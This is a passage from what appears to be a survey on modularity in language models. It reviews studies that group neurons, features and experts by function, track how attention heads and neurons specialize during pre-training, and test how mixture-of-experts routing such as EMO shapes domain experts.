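Putting all six nodes in one community gives $Q = 0$. Moving one of the bridge nodes into the other triangle's community gives 0.12. The division into triangles has the highest $Q$, as we would expect from looking at the graph. But a positive $Q$ doesn't prove that a graph has modules, because a search through enough divisions will usually find one with a positive $Q$ even in a random graph.

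### Skills, datasets and weight matrices

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, looked for communities in three 7-billion-parameter models from the Llama family. The method is only partly unsupervised, since they started with a list of 53 skills, such as planning, reading and empathy. They asked ChatGPT 3.5 which of these skills each question in 174 multiple-choice datasets required. They also pruned the model separately for each dataset, removing the weights with the smallest estimated effect on performance. They counted a weight matrix as important for a dataset if a large share of its weights survived and the pruning changed accuracy little.

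Let $B^{SD}_{ij}$ be the number of questions in dataset $j$ that need skill $i$, and $B^{DM}_{jk}$ the importance of matrix $k$ for dataset $j$. The link between a skill and a matrix is then

$$B^{SM}_{ik}=\sum_j B^{SD}_{ij}\,B^{DM}_{jk}$$

Two skills are strongly connected if they have strong links to the same matrices, and two matrices are strongly connected if they have strong links to the same skills. Bhandari and colleagues divided both graphs into communities with the Louvain algorithm, which moves nodes between communities to raise $Q$, then treats each community as a single node and repeats.

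The communities of skills did not match the four categories cognitive scientists would use: memory and attention, executive function, language, and social cognition. The adjusted Rand index was between about −0.05 and 0.08, where 0 is chance agreement. Han and colleagues' tasks scored 0.78 on the same index.

This is only weak evidence against specialization. Two skills that the same datasets require will have similar links to the matrices regardless of how the model works. Almost any exam question needs both comprehension and reasoning, so these two skills will probably look alike even though one belongs to language and the other to executive function. Weight matrices are also large units, which tend to look shared between skills. The communities of matrices did differ in their mix of skills, but Bhandari and colleagues had built them from those same skill links, so some difference was inevitable.

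Bhandari and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on datasets that matched a community's skills. Training only the matrices in that community changed their weights more than training the other sets did, but accuracy was about the same as with a random set of equal size. Training all the matrices gave the highest accuracy. The random sets were similar to the communities, though, because the researchers made them by replacing each matrix with one of the same type a layer or two away. If neighbouring layers do similar work, this comparison would miss real specialization.

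### Grouping neurons and texts at once

A fully unsupervised method has to find the functions along with the neurons. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, divide neurons and texts into $K$ pairs of groups, so that the neurons in group $U_k$ are especially active on the texts in group $S_k$. They start from a rough clustering, then move one neuron or text at a time to whichever group most improves the score

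$$\mathcal{L}=\xi\cdot\frac{K}{\sum_k \frac{1}{|U_k||S_k|}}$$

where $\xi$ is the average activity within the pairs, after adjusting for each neuron's usual level. The other factor rewards groups of similar size. Without it, the best solution might be one huge group and several tiny ones. With 100 neurons and 100 texts, two pairs of 50 by 50 give a factor of 2,500, while a pair of 99 by 99 and a pair of 1 by 1 give about 2.

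Because of the same factor, the method returns $K$ groups of reasonable size whether or not the model has $K$ modules. In Qwen2.5-3B, a group that Yu and colleagues call *Algorithmic Programming* at $K=10$ corresponds to several narrower groups at $K=20$, including one for debugging. They read this as a hierarchy of functions in the model, but any clustering of varied texts would tend to become more specific with more groups.

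These groups match human categories better than Bhandari and colleagues' communities do. A simple classifier given only the average activity of each group could predict a text's category, such as mathematics or translation, with up to 82% accuracy. But ordinary clustering methods reached 80%, so most of this success doesn't depend on the new method. Similar texts also shared neurons in Pochinkov and colleagues' untrained model, so the match may not reflect anything the model learned. The main experiments include no ablation, so we don't know whether the model needs the mathematics group to do mathematics.

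### Communities of neurons that predict the next word

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) combined an unsupervised search with ablation in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. For each of ten million prompts, they estimated how strongly each feed-forward neuron in Llama-3.1-8B affected the most likely next token, and kept the top five neurons in each layer. They then connected neurons that appeared together far more often than their individual frequencies would predict.

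Maximizing $Q$ would be a poor way to divide such a large graph, because it tends to merge small communities. Joining the two triangles from the earlier example into one community changes $Q$ by

$$\frac{1}{m}-\frac{24.5}{m^2}$$

Merging two triangles joined by a single edge lowers modularity when the graph has only those seven edges, but raises it once the graph has 25 or more, even if all the new edges are elsewhere. Shilov and colleagues instead used a score that compares the connections inside a group with a fixed threshold. They repeated the search at six thresholds to find communities of different sizes.

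They tested the communities on new prompts. The model's next-token probabilities had to change substantially when they removed a community's neurons. The probabilities had to stay nearly the same when they removed all the other feed-forward neurons in the same layers, except for a few that ranked among the most important on more than 20% of prompts. They measured the change by KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

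One community consists of six neurons across six layers and promotes words that begin with a vowel after "an". When Shilov and colleagues removed these neurons, the model continued "Diagnostic services play an" with "crucial" instead of "essential". The median KL divergence was 4.99. It was 0.053 when they kept only the six neurons and four of the frequently important ones, out of 86,016 in those layers.

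No single neuron in this group is necessary. With the rest of those layers removed, taking out any one of the six left the average divergence between 0.06 and 0.07, but taking out all six raised it to 4.56. A search that ablated neurons one at a time would therefore have missed the group. But in a community that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

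For 10.3% of new prompts, at least one community of up to 128 neurons passed the tests in one or more layers. In a smaller run, the real communities covered 9.9% of prompts, while shuffled communities of the same sizes and in the same layers covered 2.9%, so the real groupings matter. About nine-tenths of the prompts have no explanation of this kind. A successful community accounts only for the feed-forward neurons in certain layers, while the attention heads and all the other layers still run normally.

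These functions bear little resemblance to those on the usual lists. When a language model sorted 5,281 of the communities into types, 42% completed common phrases such as "each other", and 20% mainly lowered or adjusted the probability of a particular word, such as one that suppresses "fraction". Only 4% retrieved or computed something, including groups for addition and multiplication. This mix is partly due to the method, which covers only neurons at the last token and so favours those that directly promote or suppress a word. It would miss a module that processes a problem at earlier tokens.

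The tests show that a community is necessary and sufficient within its layers, but not that it is specialized. Of the prompts on which the "an" community passed, 99.7% end in "an". This percentage would leave out any other prompts on which the same neurons were necessary but not sufficient, because those prompts would fail the test.

### Neurons or learned features?

All of these methods group units that someone has already chosen, and researchers disagree about what the units should be. Many prefer the features of sparse autoencoders, the separate networks that Li and Subramani used on Gemma-2-2B. For an activation vector $x$, a sparse autoencoder computes

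$$f=\max(0,\,W_e x+b_e),\qquad \hat{x}=W_d f+b_d$$

Each number in $f$ is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of $W_d$ is its direction. There are usually many more features than numbers in $x$. Training makes the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ while penalizing the total strength of the features, so that only a few are active at once.

The case for using features instead of neurons is that many neurons seem polysemantic, which researchers usually explain by superposition. Removing a neuron that serves both French and chemistry damages both, while subtracting the French feature might leave chemistry intact. Neurons also looked nearly unreadable in early studies. Cammarata recalls that a 2023 project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons to be interpretable by its most generous measure. Goodfire itself once relied on learned features, and its *Understanding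 and steering Llama 3* describes sparse autoencoders as the most successful tools of their kind so far.

In 2026, researchers at Goodfire argued that most neurons are understandable as they are. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neurons have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. He thinks neurons that appear to mix unrelated things have mostly grown from one function into neighbouring ones. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls this a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included.

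*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) offers more systematic evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the model's experts, chosen separately for each input, raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. The researchers then had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Using only that description, another model could distinguish a passage that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

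This makes it hard to argue that neurons are generally unreadable, but the tests are not conclusive. They use random text for comparison, and a description such as "mentions Colorado" easily separates Colorado passages from almost any other text. Passages about neighbouring states would be a harder test. The evidence is also strongest for high activations, and a neuron with one clear function when strongly active could still contribute to others when weakly active.

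The argument against superposition also doesn't settle whether neurons are readable. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three other causes of polysemantic neurons, including the kind of rotation that Saha and colleagues tested for. Learned features have problems too. Shilov and colleagues point out that a sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct activations, not to capture the model's computation. It might therefore split one mechanism into several features because this lowers its training loss.

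If neurons are the right unit, researchers can rank them, measure their overlap and ablate them directly, as Han and colleagues did. They can also follow the same neuron from one checkpoint to the next. If features are the right unit, two separate functions can look shared because their neurons overlap, and researchers will miss some modules until they find the right directions. Features are also harder to follow through training, because separate autoencoders learn different sets of features at different checkpoints. Crosscoders address this problem by learning one set for several checkpoints.

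Evidence from direct comparisons of neurons and features is still limited. According to Shilov and colleagues, Arora and others found in 2026 that circuits of neurons for subject–verb agreement can be as small and faithful as circuits of features. In Li and Subramani's experiment on Gemma-2-2B, features recurred across examples of a task about twice as often as neurons did, but removing features was no more specific to the task than removing neurons. A stronger test would build communities from neurons and from features in the same model, then compare how much removing each community damages its own function and others. Even if neurons prove to be the better units, a single neuron will often be too small to count as a module, as with the six interchangeable neurons for "an".

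## How components take on their roles during pre-training

The T5 study followed groups of neurons through training, but most of the other evidence on modules comes from fully trained models. Several later studies have used checkpoints to follow individual neurons, attention heads and learned features.

Much of this work uses Pythia, an open family of language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Each model has 154 public checkpoints. The first is the random starting weights at step 0, and the next ten are at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on, doubling up to step 512. The rest come every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000, when the model has been trained on 300 billion tokens.

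### A German neuron and the phrases that depend on it

Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, followed a single neuron, number 669 in layer 3, through the training of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model. The neuron responds to German text. In the finished model, it directly raises the probability of common German tokens and also influences neurons in later layers that complete common German token sequences. Those later neurons become active only if the German neuron is active.

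Quirke and colleagues first measured how well the neuron detects German. At each checkpoint, they set a threshold on its activation to separate German from English text and computed the F1 score, which penalizes both missed German and English mistaken for German, and is 1 for a perfect detector. They then tested whether the model uses the neuron by replacing its activation with its average on English text and recording the rise in loss, the model's error in predicting the next token.

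They split this rise into a direct and an indirect effect. To measure the direct effect, they ablated the neuron but gave all later layers their activations from a normal run, so only the neuron's own contribution to the output changed. To measure the indirect effect, they left the neuron alone and gave the later layers their activations from the run without it. They used the indirect effect to find 189 trigrams (sequences of three tokens) that depend on the German neuron through later layers.

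The table shows the order of events. The steps assume that Quirke and colleagues numbered Pythia's checkpoints from zero.

| Checkpoint | Step | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 512 | The model learned nearly all the trigrams, and many German-detecting neurons appeared |
| 13 | 3,000 | Neuron 669 reached an F1 score of 0.9 |
| 20 | 10,000 | Ablating it raised the loss on German text by 0.4% |
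| 30 | 20,000 | Its F1 score reached 0.97, and ablating it began to affect the trigrams |
| 100 | 90,000 | Ablating it raised the loss on German text by over 10% |

By the end of training, ablating the neuron that detects German more than doubled the loss on the trigrams. The model had therefore learned to detect German and to complete the trigrams, each early and independently, and then gradually connected the two abilities over the rest of training. Quirke and colleagues call the result a second-order circuit, meaning one made of parts that already existed. The parts haven't merged, since one still detects German and the others still complete trigrams.

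It is unclear why the connection formed, because the model's predictions of the trigrams hardly improved after the early drop in loss. Quirke and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that the connection reduces interference. A neuron that completes a German phrase might respond weakly to similar letters in English, and making it depend on the German neuron would prevent that.

The trigrams were chosen because the finished model needs the German neuron to predict them, so they can't show how many German phrases come to depend on it. The rise from 0.4% to over 10% doesn't have this problem because it was measured on ordinary German text, but it combines the direct and indirect effects.

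Redundancy could also explain why ablating neuron 669 had so little effect at first. At some point in training, 229 neurons detected German with an F1 score of at least 0.85, most of them around checkpoint 10. If many neurons did the same job, the model could have lost any one of them without harm. But most of them had stopped detecting German by checkpoint 15, and ablating neuron 669 still had little effect at checkpoint 20, so redundancy probably doesn't explain the whole delay.

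### How much a head's weights can change

Another way to follow a component is to measure how much its weights can change before the loss rises. The less they can change, the more precisely training has set them and the more information the component contains that the model needs. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) expresses this as a number for each attention head.

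Keep all the weights outside the head fixed, and let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby settings of the head's weights that change the loss by less than $\epsilon$. The refined local learning coefficient measures how quickly this volume shrinks as the limit on the loss becomes stricter:

$$\lambda=-\lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\log_2\frac{V(\epsilon/2)}{V(\epsilon)}$$

Suppose a head has only one weight, and changing it by $w$ raises the loss by $w^2$. The loss rises by at most $\epsilon$ when $w$ is between $-\sqrt{\epsilon}$ and $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. Halving $\epsilon$ divides the length of this range by $\sqrt{2}$, so $\lambda$ is 1/2. If the loss rises only by $w^4$, the weight has more freedom near its trained value, and $\lambda$ is 1/4. A weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to $\lambda$. Ten independent weights of the first kind give a $\lambda$ of 5.

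A real head has too many weights to compute the volume directly, so Wang and colleagues sampled many small changes to the weights, favouring those that kept the loss low, and estimated the coefficient from the average rise in loss. They can also compute the loss on one kind of text, such as code, to see how much of the head's information matters for that text.

Wang and colleagues studied a small Transformer with two layers of eight attention heads each and no feed-forward layers. Early in training, the coefficients of the different heads followed similar curves. The curves later diverged, and when they clustered them by shape, the clusters matched the types they had assigned to the heads based on behaviour. Some heads attend to the previous token or to the current one. Induction heads look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. The rest mostly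 store common token sequences.

In the second layer, heads that store many sequences had high coefficients, while the induction heads and a head that matches brackets had lower ones. We would expect this if a simple rule takes less information to specify than a long list of phrases. The two induction heads had nearly the same coefficient on general text, but one had a much higher coefficient on code. Ablation supported this difference by showing that the same head mattered more for repeated patterns containing punctuation and special characters.

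One first-layer head changed its function during training. At step 8,500, it helped predict one set of token sequences. By step 50,000, ablating it mainly made the model worse at predicting closing brackets, a task that also depended on the bracket-matching head in the second layer. Further tests suggest that first-layer heads had begun to pass information to that second-layer head, which needed it for nested brackets but hardly at all for simple ones. As with the German neuron, components that had worked independently became connected later in training.

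Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the weights are at a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training. They expect the order of the heads to be more reliable than the exact values. The clusters are also small, with only eight heads in each layer. The coefficient alone doesn't show what a head does, so Wang and colleagues also needed attention patterns and ablations.

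### Heads that change while the method stays the same

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for the circuits behind four tasks, including verb agreement and working out who received an object. They studied Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using checkpoints from across all 300 billion tokens of training. In most of the models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens, and heads that copy a name from the text appeared after 2 to 8 billion. These heads emerged at about the same time as the abilities that depend on them, or just before.

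Individual heads didn't always keep their functions. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion. Successor heads raise the probability of the next item in a sequence, such as "12" after "11". The main one lost this function near the end of training, just as a head in a later layer took it up. The model's performance on the tasks stayed roughly level because other heads made up for the ones that changed.

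To find out whether the method had changed along with the heads, Tigges and colleagues examined prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The finished 160-million-parameter model finds "Mary" in three steps:

1. Induction heads detect that "John" occurs twice.
2. A second group of heads uses this information to steer attention away from "John".
3. Name-copying heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output, while other heads lower the probability of "John".

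They then measured how much each step contributed at different checkpoints. For the link between the second and third steps, for example, they ablated the second group's input to the name-copying heads and divided the effect by the effect of ablating every component that feeds into those heads. These shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads in the last step. None changed sharply when one head replaced another. The larger models worked in a similar way, although their first step also involved a type of head that the smallest of these models didn't use.

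Tigges and colleagues identified the relevant heads again at every checkpoint, starting only once all the types were present. They therefore showed that some heads were doing these three jobs at each of those checkpoints, but not that the same heads did them throughout. They tested this for only one of the four tasks, and they warn that models might solve harder tasks in more varied ways.

Even so, the result makes it harder to tell a takeover from a fusion by ablation. If the heads that once handled French no longer matter late in training, English heads may have taken over their work, or other French heads may have replaced them. The early English heads could have kept their functions in either case, so researchers also need to check which heads now handle the French questions.

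### Roles in factual recall

In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) followed all 1,024 attention heads of the open model OLMo-7B as it learned to recall facts. They tested 160 facts about ten relations, such as a country's capital or a film's director, on the finished model and on about 40 checkpoints between 20 and 838 billion tokens of training.

For each token, they traced the prediction back through the network and kept the components whose contributions passed a threshold. They gave each head the broadest role it qualified for. A general head contributes, on average, to more than 10% of all tokens in the sentences. An entity head reaches 10% only on the tokens of the subject and the answer, a relation head only on the answers for some relation, and a fact head only on the answer to a single fact. The table gives the number of heads in each role and the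 share that kept their role from one checkpoint to the next. The entity and inactive counts are calculated from the totals.

| Role | Heads at the start | Heads at the end | Kept the role |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 94 | 233 | 95% |
| Entity | 0 | 13 | 45% |
| Relation | 8 | 78 | 72% |
| Fact | 11 | 99 | 48% |
| Inactive | 911 | 601 | 96% |

Hakimi and colleagues conclude that the model first depends on general components, which later specialize. This is right for the population as a whole, since general heads fell from 83% of active heads to 55%, but few individual heads went from general to specialized. Between the first and tenth checkpoints, heads switched from general to relation or fact roles 34 times and from inactive to those roles 183 times, so most new specialists had previously been inactive. Relation heads became general 58 times, about twice as often as the reverse.

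Some of this broadening may come from how the roles are defined. A head that slowly gains influence over every prediction could pass the threshold for one fact, then for a relation, and finally for the average over all tokens. It would seem to move from a narrow role to a broad one without ever having favoured a particular fact. Small fluctuations could also switch the label of a head close to the threshold between fact head and inactive, which may explain part of the high turnover.

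Hakimi and colleagues also cite the difference between the last intermediate checkpoint and the finished model, whose sets of fact heads had a Jaccard index of only 0.2. But more than two-thirds of training happened between the two, from 838 billion tokens to 2.7 trillion, so the index is weak evidence of how quickly roles change.

The feed-forward layers looked much more stable than the attention heads, and most of them stayed general. Hakimi and colleagues point out that this may be partly an effect of size, as with circuits built from whole layers. They also used a much higher threshold for these layers than for the heads. The study includes no ablations, so it shows which components contributed to an answer but not which were necessary for it.

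### Features followed across checkpoints

Crosscoders, which learn one set of features for several checkpoints, let researchers follow features as well as heads. Let $a^t(x)$ be the activation vector at checkpoint $t$ for input $x$. The crosscoder computes

$$f(x)=\sigma\Big(\sum_t W_e^t\,a^t(x)+b_e\Big),\qquad \hat{a}^t(x)=W_d^t f(x)+b_d^t$$

The feature strengths $f(x)$ are the same for every checkpoint, but each checkpoint has its own matrix $W_d^t$ of feature directions. The loss penalizes the strength of each feature multiplied by the length of its direction. If a feature doesn't help reconstruct the activations at some checkpoint, the penalty pushes the length of its direction there towards zero. The length therefore estimates how strongly the feature is present at that point in pre-training.

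Ge, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, applied crosscoders to a middle layer of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, across 32 checkpoints. Some features, mostly responses to specific tokens, were present in the random starting weights and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000. Before that, the loss had fallen quickly while the model learned how often each token occurs and which tokens tend to follow which.

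Simple features generally came first. In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000, while those for repeated patterns and the broader context mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. But overall, complexity and timing were only moderately related. When Ge and colleagues had a language model rate the complexity of 100 features, the ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with the step at which each feature was strongest.

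Most features that formed during training also lasted, appearing at over 60% of the checkpoints. This is close to the maximum for many features, because Ge and colleagues chose more checkpoints from early training. A feature that formed at step 1,000 and never disappeared would be present at 21 of the 32 checkpoints, or 66%. Its direction would still have rotated gradually since then, so the neurons that carry it could change while the feature remained.

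The method could make features look more permanent than they are. Since $f(x)$ is shared, a feature can change its strength and direction over time, but not how strongly it responds to one input relative to another. If a feature for "iy" slowly became one for "do it yourself", as Cammarata describes for a neuron, the crosscoder would have to represent it as two or more features that replace one another.

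Ge and colleagues found such a succession in verb agreement. Features for plural nouns appeared before those that mark the end of a phrase between the subject and the verb, such as "near the desk" in "The teachers near the desk are". Three features that deal with these phrases each contributed most at a different point in training. At each stage, removing just tens of features disrupted performance on the task, and keeping only tens restored it. Another crosscoder study, *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), reports that features developed from detectors of particular tokens into detectors of grammatical groups, even after accuracy had stopped rising.

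Step 1,000 is about 2 billion tokens into Pythia's training, so these features began to form at nearly the same time as Tigges and colleagues' induction heads and soon after Quirke and colleagues' first German neurons. All three studies used models with the same training recipe, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Quirke and colleagues suspect that the early burst of learning is partly due to Pythia's warm-up, when the learning rate (which sets the size of each change to the weights) rises steadily. There are no public checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, so we can't tell the order of events in that interval.

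### The order in which skills appear

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether the order of learning depends on the training recipe. They compared Pythia with three other model families, at sizes from 410 million to 13 billion parameters, on 53 simple tasks and 38 composite tasks that chain simple ones together. For example, one composite task is to turn "run" into "RUNNING" by changing the word's form and then capitalizing it. Their implicit curriculum hypothesis predicts that skills appear in a similar order in every model, and that composite skills don't appear before their parts.

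The models learned the tasks in a similar order. Liu and colleagues recorded when each model first reached 80% accuracy on each task, and the rank correlation between two models' orders averaged 0.81 across 45 pairs of models. Copying and simple questions about who a word refers to came early, followed by changing letter case, changing word forms, translation, and finally harder or composite tasks.

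The result depends on the fixed threshold. When Liu and colleagues instead recorded when a model reached a given fraction of its own best accuracy, the correlations fell substantially. They argue that this second measure is misleading because a weak model can reach most of its low maximum without being able to do the task. That objection is fair, but the fixed threshold is also biased. It puts all the tasks a model never learns at the end of its order, so two models will agree more closely if they fail the same difficult tasks.

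The evidence that parts come first is more mixed. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task appeared no earlier than its parts. In 19 cases it came before one part, and in 3 before both. The test also counts ties as support for parts coming first. Checkpoints were roughly 20 billion tokens apart, so a model could learn a composite skill before its parts and still appear to learn them together.

Liu and colleagues also connected the order to the models' internal activations. They represented each task by a vector taken from the model's activations just before correct answers, then predicted a composite task's learning curve from the curves of tasks with similar vectors. The predictions explained 68% to 84% of the variation, depending on the model. Tasks with similar vectors therefore tended to have similar learning curves, but this doesn't show that they share components, since two skills could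 develop at the same time in separate parts of the network.

Although they suggest that reaching the accuracy threshold plausibly marks the formation of a circuit for the task, this can't be assumed. The model could predict German trigrams well long before the circuit that later handled them had formed.

### Overlap between tasks during training

To learn whether modules separate or come to share neurons, researchers need to compare the important neurons for several tasks at each checkpoint. Tracking one task gives only part of the answer. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) tracked the neurons that matter for a grammatical task in Pythia models and found that their number broadly declined during training. Most neurons in the smaller of two consecutive sets were also in the larger one, but this measure can overstate how stable a shrinking set is. If 200 important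 neurons become 100, and all 100 were in the earlier set, the overlap is 100% even though half of the original neurons are gone.

*Triple Phase Transitions* (2025) compared several tasks in OLMo-2, a later model in the OLMo family. During the same training run, the activations of some neurons came to carry information about all the tasks, while those of others did so for only a few. This evidence comes from probing, so it is only correlational, like the predictivity scores for T5.

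*Pre-carved Niches* (2026) measures the overlap more directly. It describes training a 410-million-parameter Pythia model from scratch and recording every step. For each of 14 tasks, it uses attribution patching on minimal pairs, as Han and colleagues did, and keeps the top 983 neurons, or 1% of the total. It measures overlap as Zhang and colleagues did, so the chance level is about 1%. It also tries to distinguish neurons shared specifically by a pair of tasks from early-layer neurons that many tasks use regardless of their content.

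The study describes the pattern of overlap as a "pre-carved map" that locks in, and charts it over the first 89 steps, by which point the model has read fewer than 200 million tokens. Judging by Ge and colleagues' results, the model has probably learned little by then beyond how often tokens occur and which ones follow each other, so neurons that rank high for verb agreement at step 89 may not yet help it make verbs agree. Tasks with similar words could share neurons without any learning, as similar texts did in Pochinkov and colleagues' untrained copy of Mistral. The early map would be better evidence of developing modules if it predicted which tasks share neurons tens of thousands of steps later, when the model can do them, and did so better than the overlap at step 0.

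## Training methods that make components specialize

Ordinary training rewards a language model only for predicting the next token, so any separation between, for example, medicine and code is a by-product. That separation may be enough for a researcher who wants to find a module, but not for someone who wants to run the medical part of a model without the rest. Several groups have therefore changed the training. Most start from mixture-of-experts models, which already have separate blocks of neurons and a router to choose among them.

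### What experts in standard models respond to

Researchers disagree about what a standard expert does. Some find that experts specialize in domains such as biology or code. Others find that the router chooses experts mostly by the token itself or its grammatical role, sending punctuation to one expert and prepositions to another. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, argue that both descriptions are incomplete. They collected texts on which an expert was highly active, had a language model describe what the texts had in common, and had another model test the description on new examples. After labelling hundreds of experts this way, they concluded that experts perform narrow tasks. For example, one expert works only in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and only closes brackets there.

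Herbst and colleagues also report that neurons inside experts are less polysemantic than neurons in ordinary feed-forward layers. They trained classifiers to detect 58 concepts, such as parts of speech, from a few neurons at a time. A single neuron was often nearly enough in mixture-of-experts models, but the classifiers usually needed more neurons in ordinary models.

The comparison is biased towards the experts, though. For each concept, the researchers reported the best expert in the best layer, and a layer with 64 experts offers 64 candidates where an ordinary layer offers one. They also tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, so the router may account for part of the score. If 90% of those tokens are examples of the concept and the researchers didn't rebalance them, a classifier that labels every token as an example would have an F1 score of 0.95, whatever the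 neuron does.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked below the level of the expert in six models. They scored each neuron by the total size of its contributions to the residual stream:

$$I=\|v\|\,\sqrt{\sum_t \big[p(t)\,a(t)\big]^2}$$

Here $a(t)$ is the neuron's activation at token $t$, $p(t)$ is the weight the router gives to the neuron's expert, and $v$ is the neuron's vector of output weights. They computed the scores for chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code, and kept the top 1% of neurons in each layer.

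Two samples from the same domain shared 51% to 68% of these neurons, depending on the model, while samples from different domains shared 8% to 13%, and 1% would be expected by chance. Part of the agreement within domains comes from the format of the text. When Zhou and colleagues compared multiple-choice questions with free-form text on the same subject, the overlap averaged 35% across all the cutoffs they tried, versus over 60% for two samples in the same format.

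These neurons are unevenly spread among the experts. Zhou and colleagues measured this using single-domain neurons, which are those selected for exactly one domain. A domain's enrichment in an expert is its share of the expert's single-domain neurons divided by its share of the whole layer's. If code accounts for half of an expert's single-domain neurons and a tenth of the layer's, its enrichment is 5. At a cutoff of 6.25%, the experts significantly enriched for a domain made up 13% to 23% of all experts but held 66% to 83% of that domain's single-domain neurons. On new text, the share of tokens the router sent to these experts was 4 to 26 percentage points higher for their own domain than for other domains.

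An expert enriched for one domain can still contain many neurons for other domains, so researchers can find that an expert's routing favors code without finding a clear boundary around code. Token identity accounts for some of the sharing between domains. But most of the difference between same-domain and cross-domain overlap remained when Zhou and colleagues considered only tokens that occur in every domain.

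### How load balancing works against domains

Left alone, a router may send most tokens to a few experts, so developers add a penalty for uneven use. For $n$ experts, the usual form is

$$L_{\text{LB}}=n\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i P_i$$

where $f_i$ is the share of tokens sent to expert $i$ and $P_i$ is the average probability the router assigns to it. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, point out that the effect of this penalty depends on which tokens the developers count.

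For example, a router that sends each token to one of four experts might divide mathematics evenly between experts 1 and 2, and code evenly between experts 3 and 4. Many training programs compute the penalty over a micro-batch, the few documents that one processor handles at a time. If a micro-batch contains only mathematics, both $f$ and $P$ are (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0), and the penalty is $4(1/4+1/4)=2$. Using all four experts evenly would lower it to 1, so training pushes the router to spread mathematics over all of them. Global balancing computes $f$ over the tokens from many processors. If half of those tokens are mathematics and half are code, every $f_i$ is 1/4, and the penalty for the same mathematics document is $4(1/8+1/8)=1$, so the router can keep the domains apart without raising the penalty.

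The Qwen3 models use global balancing. Of the six models Zhou and colleagues studied, Qwen3-30B-A3B had the largest routing difference between domains, at 26 points, and the older Qwen1.5-MoE had the smallest, at under 4 points. That fits the argument, but the two models differ in many other ways, and global balancing only removes a pressure against domain experts rather than rewarding them.

### EMO: one pool of experts for each document

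EMO's training encourages experts to group by domain. Wang and colleagues assume that the tokens in a document usually belong to one domain, so during training they make all of a document's tokens share a limited pool of experts, without labeling documents by domain. The model has 14 billion parameters and uses about 1 billion per token. Each layer has 127 experts that the router can select and one that is always active, and each token uses eight experts.

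In each layer, the routing works as follows:

1. The router computes a vector of probabilities $p_t$ over the 127 experts for every token $t$.
2. The program averages these vectors over the document. The $d$ experts with the highest averages form the pool $D$.
3. It sets the probabilities of all other experts to zero and rescales the rest:

$$\hat p_t(i)=\frac{p_t(i)}{\sum_{j\in D}p_t(j)}\quad\text{for } i\in D$$

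4. Each token goes to the experts with the highest rescaled probabilities. The layer weights their outputs by $\hat p_t$ and adds them to the output of the expert that is always active.

Suppose there are four experts, a pool of two, and one expert per token. A document has two tokens with probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.4). The averages are 0.3, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.25, so experts 1 and 2 form the pool. An ordinary router would send the second token to expert 4. EMO sends it to expert 2, with a weight of 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, so expert 2 is trained on a token it would not otherwise have received.

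The pool size must vary during training. In shorter training runs, a model trained with pools of 32 experts scored 36.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, when it kept 32 experts, but 33.6% with all its experts. Wang and colleagues therefore drew a new pool size for each document, anywhere from eight to the full set. This raised the score with all experts to 38.1% and barely changed the score with 32. They also needed global load balancing, because the local penalty spreads a document's tokens over many experts, the opposite of what the pool does.

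EMO and a standard model with the same architecture were trained on 1 trillion tokens, followed by a final phase of 50 billion. Their scores were close when all experts were available.

| Test | Standard model | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics problems | 13.9 | 12.0 |

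EMO scores slightly lower than the standard model in four of the five rows, and about a seventh lower on GSM8K, although Wang and colleagues say that it matches the standard model. The constraint probably reduces performance slightly.

### Keeping a quarter of the experts

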